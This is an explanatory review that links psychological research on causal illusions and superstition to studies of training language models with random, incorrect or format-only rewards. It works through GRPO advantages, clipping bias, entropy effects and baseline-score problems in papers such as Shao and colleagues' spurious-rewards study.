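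One possible explanation is the way people learn. *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality* notes that quite simple models of associative learning produce these illusions. The best known is the rule the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed in 1972. In the headache example, the rule assigns one associative strength to the tablet and another to the background, meaning everything that is there every day. Both start at zero. Each day the learner predicts relief by adding up the strengths of whatever is present, then compares the prediction with the outcome, scored as 1 for relief and 0 for none. The strength of everything that was present then changes by a fixed fraction of the error.

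With a fraction of one tenth, the tablet's average strength after 40 days is 0.27 in the top row of the table. It is 0.07 when tablets are common and relief is rare, 0.09 when tablets are rare and relief is common, and 0.02 when both are rare. The correct value is always zero. On the early days with a tablet, the tablet and the background share the credit for relief. Only days without a tablet show that the background accounts for all of the relief, and someone who seldom skips a tablet has few such days. The tablet eventually loses its share of the credit, but in the top row its strength takes about 400 days to fall below 0.01.

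This learner starts with no belief in herbal remedies and has no wish to feel in control. Her false belief comes from the learning rule and the order in which it assigns credit. Her existing tendencies affect only how often she takes the tablet.

The rule probably isn't the whole explanation. *Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon* reports an experiment in which the cause and the outcome each occurred half the time. Participants estimated both probabilities accurately but still gave the cause a positive rating, so they had the comparison available and did not use it properly.

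The same work found that the scale psychologists usually use to measure the illusion exaggerates its average size. In many experiments the scale runs from "no effect" to "strong effect", so any mistake or hesitation can only push the average upwards. When participants could also answer that the cause prevented the outcome, the illusion shrank but did not disappear, both in that experiment and in another where cause and outcome each occurred 75 per cent of the time.

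### Poor detection or a readiness to say yes

Killeen had separated a pigeon's ability to detect what it caused from its readiness to report that it was the cause, and the two can also be separated in people. *When is a causal illusion an illusion?* describes an experiment in which participants judged whether a chemical helped bacteria to survive. When survival was common, they were more ready to report that the chemical worked, but they were no better or worse at telling chemicals that worked from chemicals that didn't. Presenting the chemical more often had a similar effect, and so did awarding more points for correctly reporting a cause than for correctly reporting that there was none.

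People are generally reasonably good at judging how much their actions affect outcomes. Gomes-Ng and colleagues cite an experiment by Chatlosh and colleagues in which college students tapped a telegraph key and rated how far their taps caused them to gain or lose points. Their ratings roughly followed the real probabilities. People make mistakes mainly when their actions have little or no effect.

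Whether an outcome is good or bad can also affect whether people think they caused it. Live Science's *'It's better to be safe than sorry'* describes a game in which 371 New Zealand undergraduates judged whether their own actions had caused wins and losses. They tended to take credit for good outcomes. They could have been protecting their self-esteem, which is how many social and clinical psychologists have explained the illusion of control.

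*Pathological gamblers are more vulnerable to the illusion of control* gives reasons to doubt that self-esteem is the main cause of the illusion. Spectators can feel that they influence their team's results, and people form the same kind of illusion merely by reading that someone else took a fake medicine and felt better, even though their own self-esteem is hardly at stake. The paper's own finding, stated in its title, came from an ordinary cause-and-effect task rather than a gambling game.

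### What beliefs do to the evidence

People who badly want an outcome usually act more often to get it, so the effects of personal involvement are easily confused with those of acting often. *Illusions of causality* (Matute, Blanco and colleagues, 2015) describes experiments in which some participants tried to produce an outcome they could not control, while their partners only watched the acts and outcomes. Participants who acted more often had stronger illusions that their acts caused the outcome, and so did the partners who watched them. Since the partners had not acted, the frequent coincidence of acts and outcomes seems to have mattered more than personal involvement.

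Existing beliefs can also affect causal judgements indirectly, by changing how people act. The experiments in *Previous knowledge can induce an illusion of causality through actively biasing behavior* gave participants expectations about a possible cause that had no effect. When participants could choose when to apply the cause, their expectations changed how often they applied it, and this frequency accounted for the effect of the expectations on their final judgements. When participants could only watch, the frequency of the cause still affected their judgements, but their expectations did not.

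A belief can generate its own support even when every observation is accurate. Someone who expects a tablet to relieve headaches takes it for nearly every one. She correctly notes that relief usually follows, so she keeps taking it and gathers more of the same evidence. A sceptic with identical headaches takes it only now and then and sees plenty of recoveries without it, so the two can end up disagreeing even if reward hasn't strengthened either one's behaviour.

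People also differ in how susceptible they are. In a 2018 study by Griffiths, superstitious participants were more likely than others to think that a switch controlled an unrelated light (PsyPost's *An altered perception of illusory control* (2018)). *Individual differences in the evolution of causal illusions* cites other work in which people with stronger illusions in the laboratory also held stronger paranormal and pseudoscientific beliefs. These are correlations, and they have more than one possible explanation. Superstitious people may be readier to see causes in general, including in the laboratory, or a lifelong tendency to misread coincidences may have made them superstitious.

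Griffiths gave the everyday example of the button at a pedestrian crossing. He said that pressing it often does nothing, but people press it anyway and some believe it affects the signal. This belief need not come from a coincidence at that crossing. Most buttons people press do something, so it is reasonable to expect that this one does too, and the lights always change eventually.

If people lack the idea of a comparison, teaching it should help. In the debiasing study, adolescents learned that a remedy's success rate means little unless one also knows how many people recover without it. Those who had this lesson before judging a fake medicine judged it more realistically than those who had the lesson afterwards. Barreiro, Rodríguez-Ferreiro and Barberia (2025), in *Instructing participants about the random assignment of patients*, examined whether people go wrong because they suspect that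 treated and untreated patients differ in other ways. In two experiments, they told half of the participants that patients were assigned to treatment at random. Unlike the lesson on comparison, this information did not weaken the illusion, even when the researchers also explained what random assignment implies.

### An order that was not there

A false belief can also be more elaborate than "this causes that". In *Superstitious learning of abstract order from random reinforcement* (2022), Jin, Jensen and colleagues showed monkeys pairs of pictures and let them choose one from each pair. One set of pictures had a hidden order, which the monkeys learned reliably by earning rewards for picking the higher-ranked picture. The other set had no order, and the feedback was random.

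The monkeys behaved as though the unordered set had an order too. They consistently preferred some pictures to others, and these preferences carried over to pairs they had not seen in training. For example, a monkey that picks A over B and B over C should also pick A over C the first time it sees the two together.

Chance rewards could start this pattern. If an early choice of A happens to be rewarded, the monkey chooses A more often and collects more of the random rewards there. Jin and colleagues simulated a simple reinforcement learner that keeps a running estimate of each choice's value, and it also developed some consistent ordering from random feedback. They then tried a schedule that gave more frequent rewards for whichever picture the monkey had been choosing less, so that having a preference reduced the total reward. The simulated learner stopped forming consistent orders on this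 schedule, but the monkeys still formed them.

Jin and colleagues took this to mean that monkeys look for an abstract structure and don't just add up rewards. The monkeys had good reason to expect one, since the other set was ordered. Another possibility is that they liked some pictures better than others from the start. A fixed liking for each picture would produce a consistent order, even in new pairs, and a mild penalty might not overcome it. Either way, the order came largely from the monkeys. Accidental reinforcement is very unlikely to have sustained a preference that the schedule penalized.

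### When a false cause is cheaper than a missed one

Beck and Forstmeier (2007), in *Superstition and belief as inevitable by-products of an adaptive learning strategy*, argue that no learner could avoid these errors, even one shaped by natural selection. An animal that learns from coincidences needs some standard for deciding when a coincidence means something, much as a statistician chooses a significance level. A lax standard leads the animal to accept false causes, which they call superstition, and a strict one leads it to miss real causes, which they call ignorance. No standard prevents both mistakes, and the best one depends on how much harm each does.

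They also give existing beliefs a useful role. A learner can use earlier experience to judge which connections are likely, and so demand less evidence for a plausible cause than for an odd one. Humans also ask whether a supposed cause has any means of producing the effect. This helps when they understand the mechanism, but it also leads them to invent mechanisms.

Foster and Kokko (2009), in *The evolution of superstitious and superstition-like behaviour*, put the trade-off into a simple inequality. Suppose an animal hears a rustle in the grass. Let p be the probability that a predator caused it, b the benefit of fleeing if one did, and c the cost of fleeing. Natural selection favours fleeing when

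p × b > c

If fleeing uses 1 unit of energy and escaping a predator is worth 200, the animal should run whenever p, the probability that a rustle means a predator, is greater than 0.005. At p = 0.01, it will run from the wind 99 times out of 100 and still be better off than an animal that stays put. False alarms should be most common when real connections are fairly unlikely, because running is seldom a mistake if the rustle nearly always means a predator and isn't worth the effort if it almost never does.

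Foster and Kokko extended the model to animals that cannot judge every pair of events separately. Such an animal may have to treat all rustles alike, including kinds that no predator ever makes. Selection can then favour responding to a sign that is never connected with danger, because responding to the group of signs as a whole is worthwhile.

Foster became interested in the subject partly because he noticed that scientists, himself included, developed superstitions about their laboratory procedures (Discover's *Fingers Crossed! How Your Superstitions May Benefit You*). If an experiment worked after someone shook a test tube at a particular moment, the shake could become part of the routine. Suppose the shake takes ten seconds and a failed experiment wastes a 40-hour week. Shaking the tube is then worthwhile if the chance that the experiment needs it is more than about 1 in 14,400.

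The argument explains why people adopt a quick precaution better than why they keep it for life. With the same figures, suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the shake is necessary, and that leaving out a necessary shake would certainly ruin the experiment. Leaving it out once as a test would lose the scientist 144 seconds on average, which they would recover by skipping about 15 useless shakes. Someone who plans to run the experiment hundreds of times should therefore test the ritual. To explain a lifelong ritual, we must also assume that testing it would be dangerous or inconclusive, or that the person never thinks to test it.

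The argument is also about action more than belief. The animal can run as if there might be a predator in the grass without believing there is one, and a scientist can shake the tube while thinking it is probably pointless. The bacteria experiments fit this distinction, since people reported more causes when they were paid more for reporting one. But acting and believing are connected, because a person who always takes the precaution never sees what happens without it.

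The size of c can also change. *Reducing the causal illusion* lists some benefits that researchers have associated with causal illusions, including less anxiety and some protection against learned helplessness, in which people stop trying after a run of events they can't control. It also links the illusions to the use of treatments that don't work and may have side effects. A tablet that costs little and does no harm is a reasonable gamble on a small chance of relief. If the patient takes it in place of a treatment that works, c includes the lost benefits of that treatment, and the gamble is no longer reasonable by the same inequality.

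## Random and incorrect rewards in language-model training: the results

Because researchers can copy a language model's weights before training, they can test different rewards from the same starting state, which psychologists cannot do with a pigeon or a student. Shao and colleagues trained copies of one model with six reward signals, ranging from correct answers to coin tosses, and then tried the same signals on other models.

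### One model, six training signals

The model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, has about seven billion weights and comes from a family trained for mathematics. Shao and colleagues trained it with GRPO on DeepScaleR, a public collection of mathematics problems. In each round, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 64 problems, 1,024 in all, and the training program updated the weights eight times. Each run lasted 300 rounds.

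For the majority-vote reward, the researchers collected 64 answers to each problem from the untrained model and treated the most common one as correct, even when it was wrong. The one-example condition, which they took from earlier work, trained the model on a single problem with a correct answer. The untrained model scored 49.4 per cent on MATH-500.

| Training signal | What earned a score of 1 | Gain in points | Score after training |
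|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Matching the true answer | 29.1 | 78.5 |
| Majority vote | Matching the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 | 76.5 |
| One example | Matching the true answer to a single problem | 26.0 | 75.4 |
| Incorrect labels | Matching a particular wrong answer | 24.1 | 73.5 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 | 70.8 |
| Format only | Putting anything at all in the answer box | 13.8 | 63.2 |

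Random rewards produced nearly three quarters of the gain that came from rewarding correct answers, though more slowly. After 150 rounds, the model rewarded at random scored 65.0 per cent, and the model rewarded for correct answers scored 78.2 per cent.

Besides a fair coin, Shao and colleagues tried giving each answer a 70, 30 or 0.1 per cent chance of reward, and they report eventual gains of 15 to 20 points in each case. The gain at 0.1 per cent is surprising, because only about 1.6 per cent of groups of 16 answers would contain any reward, and groups without one do not change the weights. On average, only about one of the 64 problems in each round could have changed the weights. When the chance was zero, the score did not change, as the formula implies.

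### What the "incorrect" reward pays for

For the incorrect-label reward, Shao and colleagues kept only the training problems on which the untrained model's majority answer was wrong. They then rewarded answers that matched that majority answer, but not other wrong answers.

Suppose that among 16 answers to a problem, four are right, six give the most popular wrong answer and six give other wrong answers. Shao and colleagues' method rewards only the six popular ones. GRPO then makes those six more likely and the other ten less likely, so it penalizes the right answers no more than the unpopular wrong ones. If all 12 wrong answers were rewarded, only the right answers would become less likely.

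Rewarding any error gives a J, the measure of the checker's usefulness, of −1. Rewarding only the most common wrong answer gives a J of −0.5 in this example, and it would be closer to zero if the wrong answers were more scattered. This second reward also depends on which wrong answer the model gives, which J does not capture. To match the label, a model must carry its reasoning through to a readable and usually plausible answer.

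*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) treats the two rewards as separate conditions and calls the reward for any error "inverted". The 24.1-point gain came from the other reward, so it does not show that a model improves when training favours every error over the right answer.

Shao and colleagues suggest two reasons why their version might help. Many of the wrong labels are close to the true answer, so the reasoning behind them may be mostly sound. The reward may also work partly like a format reward, since a response can earn it only if the checker can find an answer. A third possibility is that some "wrong" labels were right. Gupta and Joshi describe another study that built an answer key from a model's mistakes, in which 16.4 per cent of the supposed mistakes proved to be correct because the official answers were incomplete or the checker failed to recognise an equivalent answer. The proportion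 in Shao and colleagues' labels may have been lower or higher.

The comparison with the other rewards is also slightly uneven because the incorrect-label condition changed the training problems as well as the reward. It used only problems that the untrained model tended to get wrong.

### Harder and newer tests

Shao and colleagues also tested the models on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult competition for school students. Each year's test had 30 questions, and they averaged the results of eight attempts.

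On the 2024 questions, training on correct answers raised the score by 15.3 points. The format reward raised it by 10.3 points and the random and incorrect rewards by 10.2 each, which is about three more questions out of 30. On the 2025 questions, correct answers kept a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed the score by anywhere from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 4.5, or between one and two questions. Shao and colleagues warn that differences below about two points may mean nothing on a test this small.

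The 2025 questions did not exist when the models' developers collected their training data. Shao and colleagues think spurious rewards mostly bring out knowledge the models already have, which would help less on unfamiliar questions. Contamination of the older tests could produce the same pattern. Two sets of 30 questions can also differ in difficulty or subject, so the contrast between the years is only suggestive.

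They report similar trends on problems from the AMC, an easier competition. The AMC gains they print are identical to the MATH-500 gains to the decimal, probably because of a copying mistake, so the exact size of the AMC effect is uncertain.

### The same rewards given to other models

Smaller and more general Qwen models behaved somewhat like the original. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which has about 1.5 billion weights, improved with the random reward only after 100 rounds, and gained just 4.9 points on the AMC problems. Two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every reward except the random one. Random rewards therefore helped fewer models than other spurious rewards did, and their effect was clearest in the models that Qwen's developers had specialised for mathematics.

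Outside the Qwen family, spurious rewards nearly always failed. Shao and colleagues tested four versions of Meta's Llama and two of OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI. OLMo2-7B started at 9.0 per cent on MATH-500 and improved substantially only when rewarded for correct answers. A version already trained on worked examples started at 21.4 per cent and became worse with the format and incorrect rewards. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct started at 36.8 per cent and improved with informative rewards, such as those based on correct answers or a majority vote, but not with spurious ones.

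OLMo2-7B had far more room to improve than Qwen2.5-Math-7B but didn't benefit from random rewards, so a low starting score isn't enough for them to help. The rewards can't explain the difference either, because Shao and colleagues used the same rewards and training setup for all the models. They attribute it to what the models learned in pretraining, in particular a habit of working through problems in code, which often led Qwen2.5-Math-7B to the right answer.

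Models that had already been trained with reinforcement learning hardly improved with any reward, even rewards for correct answers. Shao and colleagues suspect that the earlier training had left little more to gain from this method.

The comparison raised a problem for other researchers, many of whom had tested new training methods mainly or only on Qwen models. Shao and colleagues tried two of these methods on a wider range of models. One trained on a single example, and the other used the model's own majority vote on the test questions. Both worked well on Qwen models but often failed on others. In their summary for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Shao and colleagues recommend testing several model families and using spurious rewards as a control. If a new reward raises a score by 20 points and a random reward raises it by nearly as much, the information in the new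 reward can account for little of the gain.

### How much of the gain comes from a low starting score

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including Shao and colleagues', and argued that most of them reported starting scores that were too low, which made the gains from training look larger. They compared those scores with figures published by Qwen's developers and with the standardised tests in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), which Prabhu co-wrote. They found that in quite a few cases the trained model did worse than the untrained model did when properly tested.

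An untrained model can score badly because of how it is tested. The prompt, meaning the text that accompanies each question, may not suit it. The program that reads its answers may miss some of them, or a length limit may cut answers short. Chandak and colleagues argue that if training merely adapts the model to the test, researchers could get the same improvement by fixing the test, without changing the model's weights.

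They concede that part of their comparison is uneven, because Qwen's official figures come from prompts that include a few solved examples, while some of the papers gave the model none. They think a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat something as simple as adding those examples to the prompt.

Shao and colleagues tested the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 with five prompts. The last two columns below show the final score minus each starting score. The final score was 70.8 with random rewards and 78.5 with rewards for correct answers.

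| Prompt for the untrained model | Starting score | Answers the checker could read | Random-reward score minus start | Correct-answer score minus start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4 | 78.9% | 21.4 | 29.1 |
| "Math Problem:" before the question | 55.8 | 72.1% | 15.0 | 22.7 |
| Prompt from *A Sober Look* | 61.6 | 93.1% | 9.2 | 16.9 |
| Prompt from another training project, SimpleRL-Zoo | 63.2 | 85.4% | 7.6 | 15.3 |
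| Irrelevant Latin filler | 68.8 | 84.1% | 2.0 | 9.7 |

If the baseline is the untrained model's score with the SimpleRL-Zoo prompt (63.2), random rewards add 7.6 points instead of 21.4, and the format reward adds nothing, since that run also ended at 63.2. These comparisons are rough, because the trained models were tested with Qwen's default prompt and might have scored higher with another. But when Shao and colleagues repeated the training with different prompts, the runs using the default, "Math Problem:" and SimpleRL-Zoo prompts converged on similar scores, so a better prompt raised the starting score more than the final one.

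The difference between correct and random rewards is 7.7 points whichever starting score is used, but the ratio of their gains depends on that score. The random reward's gain is 74 per cent as large as the correct reward's with the default prompt's starting score, but only half as large with the SimpleRL-Zoo prompt's.

### The irrelevant prompt

The filler in the last row was "Lorem ipsum", the mangled Latin that designers use as placeholder text. It contained no instruction to reason or to put the answer in a box, yet the untrained model scored 19.4 points higher with it than with Qwen's default prompt, and higher than with any of the prompts meant for mathematics.

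Other meaningless prompts did not always help, so this one's success may be partly due to luck. But 19.4 points is 97 problems out of 500, far more than one would expect from chance variation in the answers. Easier-to-read answers don't fully explain the gain, because the checker could read more of the answers with the prompt from *A Sober Look*, but fewer of them were right.

With the filler, the untrained model answered 344 problems correctly. The model trained on random rewards answered about 354 correctly with the default prompt, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Since the filler changed no weights, the model must have been able to solve those 344 problems before training. The filler and the random rewards may have worked in different ways or helped with different problems, but nearly all of the final score could be reached without training on random rewards.

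In the abstract of their original June 2025 paper, Shao and colleagues presented the result as evidence that RLVR can elicit strong mathematical reasoning even with spurious rewards. Their February 2026 revision keeps that claim but adds a warning that random rewards can produce large gains that "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

### Repeated runs and replications

The reported gains changed noticeably between early accounts of the work. In May 2025, Nathan Lambert, one of Shao's co-authors, reported gains of 15.8 points for random rewards and 19.8 for the format reward in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*. A version that Chandak and colleagues quote gave 21.4 for random rewards and 16.4 for the format reward, and the June paper gave 21.4 and 13.8. Both rewards produced double-digit gains in all three accounts, but their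 ranking deserves little weight because the format reward ranked higher in Lambert's account and lower in the other two.

Shao and colleagues also repeated the random-reward training with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the chance events in a run. With the standard training rule, the score rose consistently. When they removed clipping, which limits how far an update may change a token's probability, scores did not meaningfully improve on average, although a few runs still reached high scores by chance. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain under the standard rule mainly to a bias that clipping introduces.

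In 2025, Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found no consistent benefit from random rewards. With the training rules RLOO and REBEL, performance stayed flat under random rewards and rose only with correct ones. With GRPO and a related rule, PPO, random rewards could raise or lower performance considerably. Like Shao and colleagues, they found that the training rule matters, but their results suggest that improvement from random rewards is much less dependable.

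In other replications, the results varied by model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* reproduced the MATH-500 gains with Qwen2.5-Math-7B but not with Llama, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that incorrect rewards substantially improved a newer model, Qwen3-8B, but not Llama or OLMo. Some models outside the Qwen family have improved too. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards helped Llama on two sets of logic problems it was already good at, and *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports gains from random rewards in other models.

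Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for a chosen share of the training questions. With 40 per cent reversed, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82 to 72.02 per cent on MATH-500. With half reversed, the rewards on average carried no information about which answers were right, and the model did not learn. Lv and colleagues used PPO rather than GRPO, and they reversed the rewards for all answers to a question together rather than giving each answer a random reward. Shao and colleagues measured a much higher starting score, 41.6 per cent, for the same model on the same benchmark, which shows how much a starting score can depend on how researchers run the test.

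Mao and colleagues show most clearly how much individual runs can vary. They trained a version of OLMo2-7B, saved early in its mid-training, with random rewards on newly generated arithmetic problems. In one condition, all 16 runs used a fixed collection of answers that an earlier version of the model had written. The best run raised the score from 13.5 to 80.0 per cent, but the average gain was only 4.5 points.

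Sixteen runs gained an average of 4.5 points, or 72 in total, and the best run accounts for 66.5 of them. The other 15 gained only about 0.4 points each on average. A researcher who ran the experiment once would probably have seen almost no improvement, but could have seen a gain of 66.5 points.

Results varied less between runs when the same version of OLMo learned from its own answers. The average gain was 13.7 points and the best run reached 57.0 per cent, so that run accounted for only about a fifth of the total gain. OLMo's failure in Shao and colleagues' experiment therefore does not mean that random rewards can never improve an OLMo model. Mao and colleagues used easier problems, an unfinished version of the model and many more runs, and any of these differences could explain why they found an effect that the earlier experiment missed.

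## How a random reward changes a language model's weights

A reward assigned by coin toss carries no information about which answers are right, so if training on it consistently raises a model's scores, the cause must be in the model or in how the training rule processes the rewards.

### One GRPO update

In each round, a copy of the model's current weights, called the old model, generates a group of responses to each question. Once these have their rewards of 1 or 0, the training program turns each reward into an advantage:

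advantage = (reward − group's average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

The standard deviation measures how spread out the rewards are. If they are all the same, every advantage is zero.

The program next adjusts the weights in several small steps. At each step it calculates a ratio for every token in every response:

ratio = token's probability under the current weights ÷ token's probability under the old weights

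Every ratio is 1 at the first step, because the weights have not yet changed. The program moves the weights in the direction that increases a total over all the tokens. Each token contributes the smaller of two quantities:

ratio × advantage

clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage

The clip function replaces a ratio outside the limits with the nearest limit. With the usual ε of 0.2, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2. If a token has a positive advantage, raising its probability increases the total until the ratio reaches 1.2. Above 1.2, the token's contribution to the total is constant, so the token no longer affects the weight update. A token with a negative advantage stops affecting the update when its ratio falls below 0.8. Clipping removes only the effects that would move a ratio further outside the limits, so a token with a ratio of 1.3 and a negative advantage still affects the update in the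 direction that lowers its probability.

Published versions of the rule differ slightly. *Reasoning or Memorization?* divides each response's contribution by its length and subtracts a penalty for moving too far from a reference model. Peter Chen and colleagues set that penalty to zero in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, as Shao and colleagues had.

### Four answers and a coin

Suppose the first three of the four answers in a group are correct, and the coin gives rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The average and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5.

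| Answer | Correct? | Random reward | Advantage | Advantage with a truthful reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | 1 | +1 | +0.58 |
| Second | Yes | 0 | −1 | +0.58 |
| Third | Yes | 0 | −1 | +0.58 |
| Fourth | No | 1 | +1 | −1.73 |

The random rewards make the wrong answer and one correct answer more likely, and two correct answers less likely. The advantages of the correct answers add up to −1, so on balance this draw pushes against correct answers.

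Other draws do the opposite. Four coin tosses can fall in 16 equally likely ways.

| Which answers the coin rewards | Number of draws | Total advantage of the three correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None or all four | 2 | 0 |
| The wrong answer only | 1 | −1.73 |
| The wrong answer and one correct answer | 3 | −1.00 |
| The wrong answer and two correct answers | 3 | −0.58 |
| One correct answer only | 3 | +0.58 |
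| Two correct answers only | 3 | +1.00 |
| All three correct answers only | 1 | +1.73 |

The average over the 16 draws is exactly zero. Turning over every coin reverses the sign of every advantage, so each draw has an equally likely opposite. A biased coin breaks this symmetry, but the average is still zero because the advantages in a group always add up to zero and every answer has the same chance of a reward.

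### Why the expected push is zero

The result holds even without subtracting the group's average. Policy gradient training moves the weights in whichever direction increases the expected reward. If the coin rewards half of all responses regardless of what they contain, the expected reward is one half for every setting of the weights, so no direction increases it.

The same point in symbols uses π(y) for the probability of response y and ∇ for the rate of change as the weights change. Each response pushes the weights by its reward times ∇ log π(y). If the reward R is independent of the response, the average push is:

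E[R] × Σ π(y) ∇ log π(y) = E[R] × ∇ Σ π(y) = E[R] × ∇ 1 = 0

The first step works because π(y) ∇ log π(y) equals ∇ π(y). The probabilities of all responses add up to 1, which is a constant, so their gradients add up to zero.

Oertell and colleagues used this result to test training rules. Under random rewards, a rule that follows the true policy gradient should leave performance unchanged when averaged over many runs. Performance stayed flat with RLOO and REBEL, but GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another.

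The proof covers only rewards that are independent of the response. Lambert pointed out in Interconnects that the coin toss is the only such reward Shao and colleagues used. A format reward depends on the answer box, and an incorrect label depends on the final answer. Both can therefore have a non-zero average effect on the weights, so their gains don't need the kind of unusual explanation that gains from the coin toss do.

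### Why common behaviour does not win automatically

When a fair coin decides the rewards, a frequent behaviour collects more rewards than a rare one, but it also goes unrewarded more often. If 10 of 16 responses use computer code and 6 use only words, the coin will on average reward five code responses and three word responses, and leave the same numbers unrewarded. GRPO makes the unrewarded responses less likely. In their slides, Shao and colleagues call the idea that random rewards favour a model's most frequent behaviour simply because it collects more rewards intuitive but inaccurate.

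The reward-inaction rule doesn't subtract a group average. Under this rule, a common act is rewarded more often, but each reward has less effect. In GRPO, a response can become less likely merely because another response to the same question was randomly rewarded. When every response in the group is rewarded, none becomes more likely, whereas in the reward-inaction model every meal makes the bird more likely to repeat the act that preceded it.

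### Why individual runs still move

The weights still move in any particular run, even though the average change is zero. Each round's coin tosses shift the weights, and the next round starts from the shifted weights, so the random shifts accumulate, although they partly cancel.

A rough calculation shows how much noise random rewards produce. In a group of 16 responses, half of them correct, a truthful reward gives the correct responses advantages that add up to +8. With random rewards, their total is typically about 2, positive or negative. Over 64 such questions, the truthful total is 512, while the random totals partly cancel and typically leave about 17, or 3 per cent as much. Noise of this size looks too weak to reproduce the effect of a truthful reward by repeatedly favouring correct answers. It could still matter if, by chance, it shifted a habit that affects many answers at once,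 such as putting the result in a box. But it should then shift the habit the wrong way in other runs.

There is also a second-order effect, because the results of equal and opposite pushes may not cancel out. Suppose the model chooses between two options, A and B, and a coin toss either triples the odds of A or cuts them to a third. The table also shows policy entropy, which measures how varied the model's choices are. It is 1 bit if the two options are equally likely and zero if the model always chooses the same one.

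| Probability of A at the start | After a push towards A | After a push away from A | Average probability afterwards | Entropy at the start | Average entropy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 25% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 96% | 75% | 86% | 0.47 | 0.52 |

In the first row, either push makes the model's choices less varied. In the second row, a push towards A changes little because A's probability is already near its maximum, while a push away from A makes the choices much more varied. Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this result for small updates without clipping. In their two-option example, random rewards lower the average entropy if the probability of A is between about 0.176 and 0.824, and raise it otherwise.

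This differs from the reward-inaction rule, which makes behaviour more uniform on average wherever it starts. It also weakens one possible explanation of a result from Shao and colleagues, who report that random rewards raised the share of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers that used code from about 65 per cent to over 90 per cent. In the two-option example, the second-order effect lowers a habit that starts at 65 per cent to about 62 per cent on average, so it cannot explain the increase, at least in this simple form.

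### Every token shares the credit

GRPO computes one advantage for each response and applies it to every token. A rewarded response might contain a useful factorisation, an error corrected in a later line, a habitual opening phrase and a boxed final answer. The update makes all of these more likely in that context, because the reward is given only at the end and does not identify which tokens contributed to it.

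If the reward is accurate, training can still favour useful steps over many responses. A factorisation that leads to right answers will appear more often in rewarded responses than in unrewarded ones. A harmless phrase that is equally common in both will be reinforced and discouraged equally on average, but not in every group. Suppose 8 of 16 responses are right, so each right response has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If the phrase happens to appear in six right responses and two wrong ones, the advantages of the responses containing it add up to +4. In another group they might add up to −4.

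Accurate rewards can therefore reinforce incidental habits for a while, much as food may strengthen a pigeon's posture along with the peck that earned it. When rewards are random, neither the factorisation nor the phrase makes a reward more likely.

The group comparison gives some protection against random rewards, because it can reinforce or discourage only differences between responses. If all 16 responses begin with the same words, the pushes on those words at the first step add up to zero, because the advantages do. In the version of the rule that divides by response length, each token in a rewarded 200-word answer gets five times the push of a token in a rewarded 1,000-word answer.

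### The case for a clipping bias

The proof that the pushes average to zero applies fully only at the first step of a round, when every ratio is 1. After that, some tokens' ratios move past the clipping limits, and clipping removes some of those tokens' pushes. Shao and colleagues argue that the remaining pushes no longer cancel.

Suppose other responses have already moved a token's probability, and the token's own advantage is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The table shows how strongly that advantage raises or lowers the token's probability.

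| Token's ratio | Push if the advantage is +1 | Push if the advantage is −1 | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 0.8 and 1.2 | Up, in proportion to the ratio | Down, in proportion to the ratio | Zero |
| Above 1.2 | None | Down, in proportion to the ratio | Down |
| Below 0.8 | Up, in proportion to the ratio | None | Up |

Clipping thus tends to return tokens to the permitted range, even though the rewards are random. The argument for a bias is that some tokens drift out of the range more often in one direction than the other, and that the pushes on the two sides differ in strength. Without these differences, the effect would be harmless.

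Chen and colleagues write the upper limit as:

new probability − old probability ≤ ε × old probability

A token's probability can rise by 0.10 before it reaches the limit if its old probability was 0.50, but by only 0.004 if its old probability was 0.02. Updates from other tokens can still move a probability past the limit.

Shao and colleagues give the example of a token with an old probability of 0.85. Its upper limit would be 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02, which no probability can reach, but it can reach its lower limit of 0.68. Clipping can therefore raise this token's probability on average but never lower it. The same is true of every token with an old probability above about 0.83.

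Unlikely tokens cross the clipping limits more easily because, as Lambert noted in Interconnects, the ratio changes more for tokens with lower probability. Suppose drift either multiplies or divides a token's odds by 1.35. A token at 0.85 moves to about 0.88 or 0.81, giving ratios of 1.04 and 0.95, and clipping has no effect. A token at 0.02 moves to about 0.027 or 0.015, giving ratios of 1.34 and 0.74, and crosses a limit either way. Its average push is half of 1.34 downwards above the upper limit and half of 0.74 upwards below the lower limit. The downward push is stronger, so the rare token loses probability on average, and the more likely tokens gain it.

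The drift in this calculation is invented, but a rule that worked this way would amplify a model's existing tendencies even under random rewards.

Shao and colleagues tested the explanation by switching clipping off and, separately, by keeping the current model identical to the old one during training, so that every ratio stayed at 1. Neither change produced a reliable gain. With clipping, the model also used code more often, as Lambert and his co-authors had expected. The starting model and the coin-flip reward were the same throughout, so these comparisons are fairly direct evidence that clipping mattered in their setup.

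### The case against it

Chen and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion after training the same model on the same DeepScaleR problems, with the same group size, learning rate and clipping limits. During training, clipping was active on about 0.1 per cent of tokens on average and never on more than 0.2 per cent. Performance often improved when they disabled clipping and could decline when they kept it.

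They also tightened the clipping threshold ε from 0.2 to 0.15 and 0.1, with six runs at each setting. Some runs failed to improve, but the successful ones reached about 70 per cent on MATH-500 at every setting. If clipping caused the gains, one might expect its strength to matter more.

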